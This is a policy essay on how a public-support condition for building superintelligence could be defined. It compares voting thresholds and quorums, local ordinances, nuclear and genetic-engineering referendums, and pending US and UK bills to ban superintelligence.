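Public support for superintelligence could be defined as a named population's agreement to a specific proposal, given after independent experts have studied it and before the developer does anything irreversible. People could withdraw their agreement until that point. Because developers could lose control during training, people would have to agree before the final training run. This definition is much more precise than "strong public buy-in", and it covers who would build the system and how, which a poll about "superintelligence" leaves out.

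But the British policy sets no percentage, and an earlier search for a site showed why someone should settle such details first. In 2012 the pollster Ipsos MORI asked residents of Cumbria, in north-west England, whether their area should continue looking for a site. In Copeland, home of the Sellafield nuclear plant, 68% were in favour and 23% against, while in neighbouring Allerdale 51% were in favour and 37% against. Both district councils voted to continue in January 2013, but the county council's cabinet voted 7–3 against, which ended the search there despite the strong support in Copeland.

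### How large a majority

A simple majority is the obvious starting point. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. A supermajority rule, such as two thirds, doesn't treat both options alike because it favours the one that wins when the threshold isn't reached, which here would be the ban.

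Requiring a supermajority to lift a ban on superintelligence favours the ban, so the requirement needs a justification. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, offers a general one. As the required majority grows, other people become less likely to impose something harmful on any given person. But reaching agreement also takes more time and bargaining, because a few holdouts can demand large concessions for their votes. The best threshold minimises the combined burden of expected harm and bargaining, so it should be higher for decisions that could do people grave harm.

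By this reasoning, permission to build superintelligence should need more votes than permission to build a bypass. But the political scientist Douglas Rae objected that inaction can harm people too, and a supermajority rule doesn't protect them from that. A rule that makes the ban hard to lift doesn't help the dying woman who hopes superintelligence will cure her. A moderate supermajority seems easier to defend than a very high one, because it adds protection against irreversible mistakes while still giving weight to what the ban's opponents could lose.

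A country can also require majorities in several regions. Australia's constitution can be changed only with a majority of voters nationally and majorities in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62% of voters supported holding elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, but the proposal failed because it won in only three states. The rule stops a few populous states from deciding for the rest. It also gives voters in small states much more influence than voters in large ones, which is hard to justify when everybody faces the same risk of death from superintelligence.

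### People who stay at home

A majority of voters may be a small part of the public. If 30% of those eligible take part and 60% of them vote to lift the ban, only 18% of the electorate has voted to lift it.

A quorum is meant to prevent this by requiring a minimum turnout, but it can encourage opponents to stay at home. Suppose half the electorate must vote. Supporters make up 45% of the electorate and will all vote, opponents make up 10%, and the rest don't care enough to vote. If the opponents vote, turnout is 55% and the proposal wins easily. If they stay at home, turnout is 45% and it fails. In a 1999 Italian referendum, about 91% of voters supported changing the electoral law, but the result had no effect because turnout was 49.6%, just under the required half.

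Another kind of quorum requires a minimum share of the whole electorate to vote yes. Opponents then gain nothing by staying at home, because abstaining has the same effect as voting no. But the rule also treats people who are ill or indifferent, and dead people still on the register, as if they had voted no. When Scotland voted on having its own assembly in 1979, Parliament required 40% of the electorate to vote yes. The proposal won 51.6% of the votes, but that was only 32.9% of the electorate, so Scotland got no assembly. Before calculating that percentage, officials subtracted about 90,000 names from the register, their estimate of how many belonged to people who had died, registered twice or lost the right to vote.

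### Bloomington's 95% rule

In 2026 Dave Rollo, a city councillor in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed a far stricter rule of this kind. His ordinance would ban superintelligence in the city, and the ban could end only if more than 95% of registered voters agreed. The council had already voted 9–0 in June for a resolution he sponsored, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence until there was a guarantee that it would align with human values and well-being. That resolution did not require public support.

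If the city had 50,000 registered voters, more than 47,500 of them would have to vote to lift the ban. At 60% turnout only 30,000 people vote, so the ban would stay even if all of them voted to lift it. Turnout would have to exceed 95% for the ban to be lifted at all, and at 96% turnout about 99% of voters would have to say yes. Australia, where voting is compulsory, had a turnout of roughly 90% in its 2025 election.

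Errors in the voter register create a further problem. In 2012 the Pew Center on the States estimated that about one in eight American voter registrations was invalid or significantly inaccurate. If one name in 20 on Bloomington's register belonged to someone who had died or moved away, which is quite possible in a university town, the ban could never end, because the total could not exceed 95% even if every remaining voter said yes.

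The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on November 4, with two of its nine members absent. The seven votes were 78% of the full council, so this unanimous vote would have failed a 95% test like the one Rollo proposed for the city's voters.

*Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that the council adopted several amendments before that vote, partly to narrow the ordinance and protect ordinary users of AI. It is uncertain whether the 95% rule survived these amendments. *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (WBIW, 2026) describes a temporary ban on distributing and deploying superintelligence, with civil penalties, while state and federal law is lacking, but doesn't mention a vote by residents.

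The ordinance attracted ridicule, and Sandweiss (2026) titled his report for Indiana Public Media *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on November 19, citing the effect on local research, doubts about the city's legal authority, and the difficulty of enforcing a ban without monitoring private digital activity. Rollo told Askins that he still hoped to agree on a version the mayor would sign.

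The council's first chance to override the veto was its December 2 meeting, where it needed six votes out of nine. Even with an override, a 95% rule might not have protected the ban for long, because a city council can normally repeal an earlier council's ordinance by a simple majority. A demanding release condition has little force unless it is in a constitution, a treaty or another law that is hard to change. Otherwise, politicians who want to lift the ban can remove the condition first.

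### Support that lasts

The same council also shows how quickly support can disappear. In June it voted 5–4 to close part of a shopping street to cars for more than seven months each year, and Thomson vetoed that as well. Six weeks after the first vote, Rollo withdrew his support and an attempt to override the veto failed 4–4, two votes short, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*.

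If support can fade that fast, one vote is poor evidence that a population has accepted something permanent. Nevada addresses this by requiring voters to approve a citizens' amendment to the state constitution at two consecutive general elections. In 2022, 53% voted for an amendment introducing open primaries and ranked-choice voting. In 2024 only 47% did, so it never took effect. Under a single-vote rule, Nevada would have adopted a system that most voters rejected two years later, although the state could at least have repealed it.

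A right to withdraw gives similar protection after a successful vote. A government could grant permission for one stage of development at a time and require a new vote before the next, or let permission expire after two years. In Britain's nuclear waste policy, the right ends when residents approve the store in the test of public support, because building it then becomes a commitment. With superintelligence, the right would be useful only while people could still stop the project.

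If permission were temporary, a developer might not spend billions on a system that voters could forbid halfway through, or might rush to finish before voters could change their minds. Linking permission to stages of the work would be safer than linking it to dates, because the developer would gain less by rushing.

### Comparing the rules by their mistakes

Any rule could mistakenly lift the ban when the public does not really support building superintelligence, or keep it when the public does. A simple model shows how the choice of rule affects the chance of each mistake. Suppose a population has a settled level of support, which is its average over several years, but the result of any one vote differs from it because of recent news or the quality of the campaigns. Suppose also that these differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and independent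 from one vote to the next. The table gives the chance that each rule would lift the ban.

| Settled support | One vote, more than 50% needed | Two votes, more than 50% needed both times | One vote, more than 60% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 84% | 71% | 16% |
| 65% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 84% |

With a single vote and a simple majority, a population that mostly opposes superintelligence would have a 16% chance of approving it. A second vote reduces this to 3%, and a lasting majority of 55% could still approve superintelligence most of the time. The 60% threshold almost eliminates accidental approval, but it usually blocks that majority. Bloomington's rule would never lift the ban at any of these levels of support, so it rules out accidental approval but always blocks the 55% majority.

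A second vote is less useful if the same influence distorts both results. A company could shift both by advertising heavily before the first vote and throughout the two years until the second. Waiting for the second vote also prolongs the ban by two years, and many people would die as a result if Bostrom is right about the benefits and the system would have been safe.

The harm from lifting the ban by mistake would depend on how reliable the scientific consensus on safety was. If the scientists were right, a mistaken vote would not kill everyone, though it might force most people to live in a world they had rejected. If the scientists might be wrong, the public's refusal would be a second safeguard, and a higher threshold would be easier to justify.

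Two votes also seem closer to the ordinary meaning of "strong" support than one vote with a very high threshold, because they test whether people still agree after having time to reconsider. Anyone who thinks 55% is too small a majority could require 60% both times. In the model, settled support of 55% would then lift the ban 3% of the time, and settled support of 65% would lift it 71% of the time. A modest quorum, such as the 40% of the electorate that Scotland needed, would prevent a small minority from deciding for everyone else.

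Legislators would have to set the required level and duration of support before the campaign began. If polls already showed 58% in favour, the companies would argue for a simple majority and their opponents for 60%, each partly because of the result that threshold would produce.

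## What referendums on nuclear power and genetic engineering showed

In 1980 Oregon voters passed Measure 7, which set two conditions for building a nuclear power plant in the state. The federal government must have licensed a permanent site for the most radioactive waste, and a majority of Oregonians must approve the plant in a statewide vote. The measure passed by 53.2% to 46.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 7, Voter Approval for Nuclear Waste Facilities Initiative (1980)*. It is still in force. Measure 7 is the closest precedent for the *Statement on Superintelligence* because it combines a safety condition with a public support condition.

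Some places have already required a technology to win public support first. Montana and Massachusetts passed laws similar to Oregon's, and several countries have held national votes on nuclear power or genetic engineering. It is less clear whether a technology can meet such a condition. Kazakhstan's voters approved a nuclear plant in 2024, though under an authoritarian government, and no plant has passed Oregon's test.

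### How Measure 7 works

A company that wants to build a reactor in Oregon applies to the state's Energy Facility Siting Council, which must first find that the licensed waste site exists. If the council then proposes to approve the plant, voters decide at the next statewide general election, according to Public.Law's *ORS 469.597*. Unlike the Statement, Oregon's law names a body to judge the safety condition, sets when the vote happens, and makes a simple majority enough.

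But the United States has no such waste site, so the council has never been able to send a plant to the voters in the 46 years they have had the right to approve one. Nuclear News' *Oregon bill would create new feasibility study* (2026) calls the result an effective moratorium. Even if 90% of Oregonians wanted a plant, the council could not hold the vote. The Statement's conditions could prevent a vote in the same way if a referendum had to wait for scientists to agree, though it would make little sense to ask the public to approve a system that many scientists still thought unsafe.

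Measure 7 applied only to new plants. Trojan, Oregon's one commercial reactor, ran until 1992, and voters rejected proposals in 1986, 1990 and 1992 to close it. They may have been biased toward the status quo, or they may have had good reason to trust a plant they had lived with for years more than one that nobody had built.

### Repealing the right to vote

Montana's voters adopted a rule in 1978 requiring their approval for any nuclear plant, with 65% in favour, according to MEIC's *Don't Overturn a Citizen Initiative!* (2021), a leaflet from an environmental group that defended the rule. The state never asked them to approve a plant. In 2021 the state legislature repealed the rule, along with special safety and liability requirements for nuclear plants. The sponsor, Derek Skees, mocked the idea of deferring to people who "thought disco was good music", Missoula Current reported. He also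 argued that legislators were better able than the public to make complex energy decisions.

His joke contains a reasonable objection. Many of the people who voted in 1978 had died by 2021, and many of those living under their rule had never voted on it. But the rule let later voters decide whether to build a plant when a company proposed one, and the repeal took that decision away from them.

Opponents needed 25,468 signatures to force a referendum on the repeal. According to Ballotpedia's *Montana Voter Approval for Nuclear Facilities Referendum (2022)*, the state cleared the petition for signature gathering on September 15, 2021, and announced on November 2 that it had failed, so the organisers had at most seven weeks to collect signatures.

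Massachusetts has had its law since 1982, when 67% of voters approved it. The City of Somerville's *1982 Nov 2 :: State of Massachusetts :: Question 3* lists five findings the legislature must make before the public can vote on a plant. The plant must be the best way to meet the state's energy needs, and there must be a licensed site for its waste, an emergency plan, limits on radioactive pollution, and a proven way to dismantle the plant. The lack of a licensed waste site would block a vote in Massachusetts too.

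Governor Maura Healey proposed repealing the law in 2025. Her administration complained that no other energy source needs a statewide vote (WBUR, 2025). Supporters of repeal also say the vote works as a ban, because companies will not plan a reactor that the public might reject. Diane Turco, who campaigns against nuclear power, replied that the law "protects the public" and that the government should follow it (Barnes, 2026, *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill*).

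Companies may be staying away because political support could change, rather than because of the vote. A spokesman for Holtec, which owns the site of the state's last nuclear plant, told the Plymouth Independent that repeal alone would not persuade anyone to finance a reactor there, because a project costing billions needs support from several successive governments. An AI company would face the same problem if the next legislature could withdraw its permission. The signatories of the Statement would have little objection if this discouraged developers, but people who wanted superintelligence might then never get a proposal to vote for.

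The two chambers disagree about the repeal. The House voted 128 to 27 in February 2026 for an energy bill that included it, and the Senate voted 32 to 8 in July for a version that kept the public vote, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to energy affordability, clean power and economic competitiveness* (2026). Both bills covered many other subjects, so the totals do not show how many legislators cared about the referendum. Repeal was still under discussion on November 30, according to Healy's *Power moves and penny pinches* (2026), and the negotiators have until January 5 to agree.

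According to Healey's summary of her proposal, quoted by the Athol Daily News, 14 states have a nuclear moratorium or something similar, and eight have lifted theirs at least partly since 2020. Oregon has kept its restrictions. Legislators there introduced at least ten nuclear bills in 2025, and none passed. One would have allowed a small reactor in Umatilla County with the approval of local voters instead of voters statewide. In January 2025 a private citizen also filed a petition to repeal the restrictions, according to the Oregon Elections Division's *Initiative Petition* (2025). If it qualifies, Oregonians will vote in November 2028 on whether to repeal restrictions that voters originally imposed.

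### Five national votes

The American laws produced no votes on actual plants, so the evidence about how people decide has to come from elsewhere.

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Should a law opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant take effect? | 64% | 50.5% no | The plant never opened |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power? | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%; the rest blank | Six more reactors started; parliament later abandoned the phase-out |
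| Switzerland, June 1998 | Ban GM animals, the release of GM organisms, and patents on GM plants and animals? | 41% | 66.7% no | Research continued under a stricter law |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | Ban GM crops and livestock from farms for five years? | 42% | 55.7% yes | Parliament has extended the ban to the end of 2030 |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Should the Maanshan nuclear plant continue operating if regulators confirm it is safe? | 29.5% | 74% yes, but too few votes | The plant stayed shut while its owner studied a restart |

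Austria's government held a referendum on opening a nuclear plant only after the plant was complete. The no side won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so the plant would have opened if some 15,000 no voters had voted yes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power apparently voted no to get rid of him. Kreisky stayed on and won the next election comfortably.

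The result therefore probably did not measure what Austrians thought of the reactor, but it still settled the matter. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month and added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

Austria's vote shows that people can reject a project even after their government has spent a great deal of money on it. But Austria could safely hold the vote so late because an unused reactor is not very dangerous, and the Zwentendorf plant has stood unused ever since. A developer that had finished training a superintelligence might already have lost control of it. Even if the system were safely contained, its owners and rival governments would have strong reasons to use it even if voters rejected it.

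### A ballot without a yes

Sweden held its referendum after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. All three options on the ballot, called Lines, would eventually end nuclear power. Lines 1 and 2 would let the country run up to 12 reactors, including six that had not yet started, and phase them out as demand for electricity allowed. Line 2 differed mainly by adding energy saving and public ownership of power plants. Line 3 would stop the expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years.

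No option on the ballot would have kept nuclear power permanently, and none won a majority. The result can be read as 97% of voters choosing a phase-out, or as the 58% who backed Lines 1 and 2 choosing to double the number of reactors. Parliament acted on both readings. It set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, and meanwhile the number in operation rose from six to 12.

In 2010, ten Swedish nuclear reactors were still running, and parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace them. In 2023 it removed the limit of ten reactors. Parliament could make both changes without another referendum because the one in 1980 was only advisory.

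A ballot on superintelligence could easily have the same fault. Suppose it offered a ten-year delay, a delay until scientists agree, and a permanent ban, and each got about a third of the vote. Politicians could truthfully say either that two thirds of the public wanted superintelligence eventually or that two thirds had refused to let it go ahead on a fixed date. The result of a yes-or-no vote on one proposal is harder to interpret in conflicting ways.

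### Yes votes that changed little

Taiwan did hold a yes-or-no vote, and its question also combined a safety condition with a public one. Nearly three quarters of voters wanted the Maanshan plant to operate, provided that regulators approved. But Taiwanese law requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million people, and only 4.3 million voted yes. Voters were also asked, oddly, whether the plant should *continue* operating, although its last reactor had shut down three months earlier.

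President Lai Ching-te had argued that a single vote could not settle a scientific question like nuclear safety. By the end of 2025, however, his economics ministry had accepted the state power company's finding that restarting the plant was feasible, so it may restart despite the failed referendum.

In a 2018 referendum in Taiwan, 59% of voters chose to repeal a law requiring every reactor to close by 2025. The government deleted the deadline, but the result did not oblige anyone to run a reactor. The government let each reactor's licence expire, and they all closed by 2025 anyway.

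That would be less of a problem for superintelligence. The vote that the Statement's supporters want would only permit development, not require it, and companies already want to build. The supporters would need a *no* vote to be binding. An advisory vote like Sweden's would not be enough if legislators were free to lift the ban anyway.

### Voting after an accident

Many of these votes followed a disaster. In 1976, before Three Mile Island, 58% of Oregon voters rejected a measure that would have tightened safety rules and required two thirds of each legislative chamber to approve every nuclear site. They passed Measure 7 the year after the accident. Italians voted against nuclear power a year and a half after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. When their government tried to revive it, 94% of voters opposed the plan in another referendum, three months after the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

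The Three Mile Island accident cannot fully explain these results, since the two Oregon measures differed and Montana's passed before the accident. It is also reasonable for voters to reconsider after a reactor melts down. The danger is that a government will time a vote on AI to suit itself, for example by calling one soon after a medical breakthrough or delaying one after a disaster. Under Measure 7, the date of the vote depends on the application, so the government at least cannot choose it.

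### Switzerland's two answers on genetic engineering

The 1998 proposal would have outlawed the genetically modified mice that medical researchers use to study disease. Scientists demonstrated against it in Zurich and Geneva, and two thirds of voters rejected it. In 2005, a majority in every Swiss canton voted to ban farmers from growing GM crops for five years. Researchers could still study the crops, and shops could sell approved imports.

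Swiss voters apparently thought that medical research was worth the risk but that modified crops offered them little they wanted. If they had simply feared genetic engineering, they would have supported both bans. Members of the British discussion groups on GM crops similarly saw medical benefits but preferred to delay the crops. The Swiss result suggests that a public might permit narrow AI systems for medicine while refusing superintelligence, if people could vote on each separately.

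The crop ban was supposed to end in 2010. Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in 2025, without another referendum. Opponents of an extension could have forced one by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. In 2012 a national research programme found that GM crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, and parliament extended the ban again a few months later.

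A critic of public-support conditions could reasonably call Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops a temporary measure that became permanent by habit. The ban's supporters could answer that voters had other reasons for refusing the crops, such as protecting the reputation of Swiss farming, which evidence of safety did not remove. But the only direct measure of what the public wants is now 21 years old. If the original amendment had required a new vote every five years, there would be a more recent one.

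### One territory, and a second chance

Each of these votes applied to only one territory, and people could reverse the result. When the Swiss banned GM crops, farmers elsewhere went on growing them, and the Swiss could watch what happened. Sweden decided to give up nuclear power but reversed that decision before fully carrying it out. A country that had approved a reactor could later shut it down.

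If a country voted against building superintelligence, its people would still be at risk from a system built elsewhere. Nuclear power, a much smaller danger, has already crossed borders in this way. Austrians voted against opening their own reactor, and eight years later the explosion at Chernobyl, about 1,000 kilometres away, left parts of Austria among the most contaminated places in western Europe. A vote for superintelligence in one country might also expose everyone to a mistake that no later vote could correct.

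### Has anyone proposed a vote on superintelligence?

Few of the many demands for a public decision include a detailed proposal for a referendum. In a paper on AGI, Harvard's Ash Center (2024) called it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue the technology on their own, and said society should ask whether to build it at all. A Change.org petition, *We Did Not Consent*, asks for a global council that could authorise or halt AGI projects, and for "referendum-style processes" to let the public be heard. The wording doesn't specify who would vote, on what question, or whether the result would be binding. Dave Rollo's 95% rule in Bloomington was much more specific, but it covered only one city.

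Campaigners would not need to wait for a government, because citizens in 21 US states can put a law on the ballot themselves, according to Ballotpedia. In Oregon, they need signatures equal to 6% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. They could copy Oregon's Measure 7 but require a scientific panel's finding instead of a licensed waste site. A company could respond by training its system in another state, so the law would mostly show what voters thought.

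The closest thing to a vote on AI so far has been voting on data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI systems. On November 3, 2026, voters in American towns and counties decided 41 measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia). They passed five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

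The wording of the question seems to have made little difference. Voters passed 27 of the 28 measures that proposed limits on data centres or expressed opposition to them, where opponents had to vote yes. They rejected all 13 measures that proposed to help data centres or expressed support for them, where opponents had to vote no. Opinion on data centres was evidently firmer than opinion on free speech in Elmo Roper's 1940 experiment, in which many more people would "not allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them.

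These results do not show that Americans would vote against superintelligence. Measures reach the ballot where people care enough to organise, so the 41 places are not typical. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution. Someone who votes against a noisy data centre nearby may be happy for a company to train the same AI in another state.

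Two of the measures resemble Measure 7 because they require voters' approval before construction. Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold a vote if a data centre planned for a former industrial site would cost more than $450 million. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over half a million gallons of water a day. Those limits make sense for residents worried about their bills and water supply, but a company that stayed below them could train any AI model there without voters' approval.

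## Legislative votes as the way to give or refuse permission

The United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution provides no way to hold one. Residents of a town can vote on a data centre, but a lasting national decision on superintelligence would have to come from Congress. Britain has held only three national referendums, and Parliament decides nearly everything else. Unlike voters with a yes-or-no ballot, a legislature can also question witnesses, change the terms of a proposal, and come back to it a month later.

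### Three ways to write the law

The simplest law makes building superintelligence a crime and sets no condition for ending the ban. Legislators can still repeal it, as they can any ordinary law, and they cannot stop their successors from doing so. Repeal would not require consulting anyone or waiting for a finding about safety, and it could be one clause in a bill about something else. The Massachusetts House tried to end the state's nuclear referendum this way, in an energy bill.

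A ban with an authorizing vote also keeps superintelligence illegal, but the law sets out in advance how legislators may permit it. A regulator might first have to report on a particular project, and legislators would then vote on that project alone. Nobody could hide such a vote in a budget, and citizens could look up how their representative voted. This procedure might also make the ban easier to lift, because most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, but a law can provide for a prompt decision by simple majority.

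Under an expiring permission, developers may build superintelligence for a fixed period, say two years, after which the ban returns unless legislators vote to continue the permission. The expiry date matters because legislators do nothing about most subjects most of the time, and if they had lifted the ban for good, superintelligence would stay legal until they voted to ban it again.

In 1965 Britain's Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder, but with an expiry date. Hanging would return in July 1970 unless both houses voted to make abolition permanent, which they did in December 1969. But legislatures can start to renew a law routinely. In 2008 the US Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and it renewed this power in 2012, 2018 and 2024 over strong objections. By then the agencies relied on it. A company that had spent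 $100 billion on a half-built system could similarly argue, when its permission came up for renewal, that it was too late to stop.

A plain ban lasts only until a legislature votes to end it. Suppose each new parliament has a 30% chance of containing a majority for building superintelligence, regardless of the previous parliament's view. The chance that four parliaments in a row keep the ban is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so there is a 76% chance that one of them lifts it within about 20 years. If the result were irreversible, later parliaments could not undo it by restoring the ban.

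Sweden's parliament can normally amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. If lifting the ban likewise required two successive parliaments to agree, the chance of it being lifted within the same four parliaments would fall to about 22%. Voters would also go into an election knowing that the decision was pending.

### The bills in Congress and Parliament

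Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar released the text of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Researchers and engineers at leading AI companies endorsed it, including one who works on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

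The ban covers more than the Statement does. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes AI that merely matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and AI that could disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to modify their own functions or deceive people.

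The bill would ban superintelligence outright and temporarily pause less capable systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Researchers estimate that OpenAI passed that level with GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would end without another vote in Congress once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system.

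So a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, much as the government blocked IVF funding by letting its ethics board lapse.

When Sanders announced the bill, he said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Neither the summary nor the reports on the introduced text mention a way for people to do this. Sanders could defend passing a ban as carrying out the wishes of most Americans, on the grounds that they already oppose superintelligence, but a later Congress could end it without finding out whether they had changed their minds.

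The British bill is another plain ban. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life, and hoping to cure a disease would be no defence.

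The draft has no expiry date, no condition for lifting the ban and no test of public support, so Parliament could permit a superintelligence only by changing or repealing the Act. It would have a say in smaller matters. Ministers would need its approval to add a skill to the list of dangerous ones, or to remove a supplier of computing power from a public register. They could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, and would have to give Parliament their reasons for each renewal.

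The closest thing to an authorizing vote is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, six months before the ban. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed one or more laws that "expressly" ended the moratorium. Those laws would also have to require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and let affected communities approve or reject each new data centre.

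The bill's findings quote the Statement's demand in full, including "strong public buy-in". But findings only explain why Congress is acting, and the bill doesn't make public support for superintelligence a condition of anything. Even if a community refused a data centre, a company could train a superintelligence in the ones it already had. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions the bill lists.

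Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose a milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers of the most advanced systems from deploying them unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The programme would test for signs of superintelligence, and the Energy Department would have to draw up a plan for longer-term oversight.

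According to CongressDocket, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high as in the Sanders–Casar bill, and the department could change the definition only with Congress's approval. This gives legislators some control, but they would not vote on whether a company could build a superintelligence. If researchers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, those systems would be exempt from testing until Congress acted.

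| Bill | What would end the restriction | Role for the public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Repeal for the ban; a staffed department with rules for the pause | None mentioned | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Repeal | None in the published draft | Introduced as a private member's bill |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | A new law that expressly ends it | Communities approve or reject data centres | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 |
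| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Taking part in federal testing | None mentioned | Sent to the same committee in September 2025; no floor debate by June 2026 |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Cappelletti gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists only two cosponsors for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Any American bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

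Sobel's bill has poor prospects too. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills, which come from individual members rather than the government, very rarely become law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but not a ban.

Neither bill to ban superintelligence therefore includes the Statement's condition of public support. Omitting it is consistent if their sponsors believe, as supporters of a permanent ban do, that no vote could justify the risk. But an ordinary law cannot make a ban permanent. By not specifying conditions for lifting the ban, the sponsors have left those conditions to whichever majority later wants to repeal it.

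### Britain's vote on mitochondrial donation

Parliament has already used an authorizing vote to lift a ban on a controversial technology, mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause fatal diseases. In the procedure, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

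British law banned doctors from using genetically altered eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to make regulations allowing an exception for mitochondrial disease, but only if both houses approved them.

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, then convened an expert panel that reported on safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics judged in 2012 that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe enough. The regulator also consulted the public through discussion workshops, open meetings, a representative survey and a questionnaire that anyone could answer. It concluded in 2013 that the public broadly supported the treatment, although most people who answered the open questionnaire opposed it, much as volunteers in the debate on GM crops had opposed those crops.

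The government consulted again on draft regulations in 2014. On February 3, 2015, after a 90-minute debate, the House of Commons approved them by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords later approved them by 280 to 48. The parties let their members vote their conscience. The Church of England and the Catholic bishops thought the decision premature. The regulator waited for another scientific review before allowing the treatment in December 2016, and it still had to approve every patient. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births, and none of the babies showed signs of mitochondrial disease.

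Experts reported on safety and researchers measured public opinion before Parliament lifted the ban, which resembles the Statement's two conditions. The process also partly avoided Ostrogorski's paradox, because members of Parliament voted on one question without party orders. However, voters had elected those members in 2010 for other reasons, and most voters had probably never heard of mitochondrial donation.

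Parliament also accepted weaker evidence of safety than superintelligence would need. The expert panel had found nothing to suggest that the techniques were unsafe, but it had not shown that they were safe. That was a reasonable basis for offering a treatment to a few families who wanted it and faced a terrible disease without it. As with IVF, doctors could also have stopped if the first cases had gone badly.

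The United States, by contrast, blocked the same technique. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to create babies with heritable genetic changes. The ban is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done repeatedly. These renewals have not led to regular debate about the technique, because the ban is a short passage in a law that legislators must pass to keep the government running.

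### How Congress overruled Nevada

Congress tried to provide the licensed waste site that Oregon's Measure 7 requires. In 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the only site the government would study, although many Nevadans objected.

The law on nuclear waste let the state chosen for a waste site veto the choice, but Congress could override the veto by simple majorities in both houses. President George W. Bush recommended a site in Nevada in February 2002, and the state's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed it in April. The House voted 306 to 117 in May to override the veto. In July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the matter and then approved the site.

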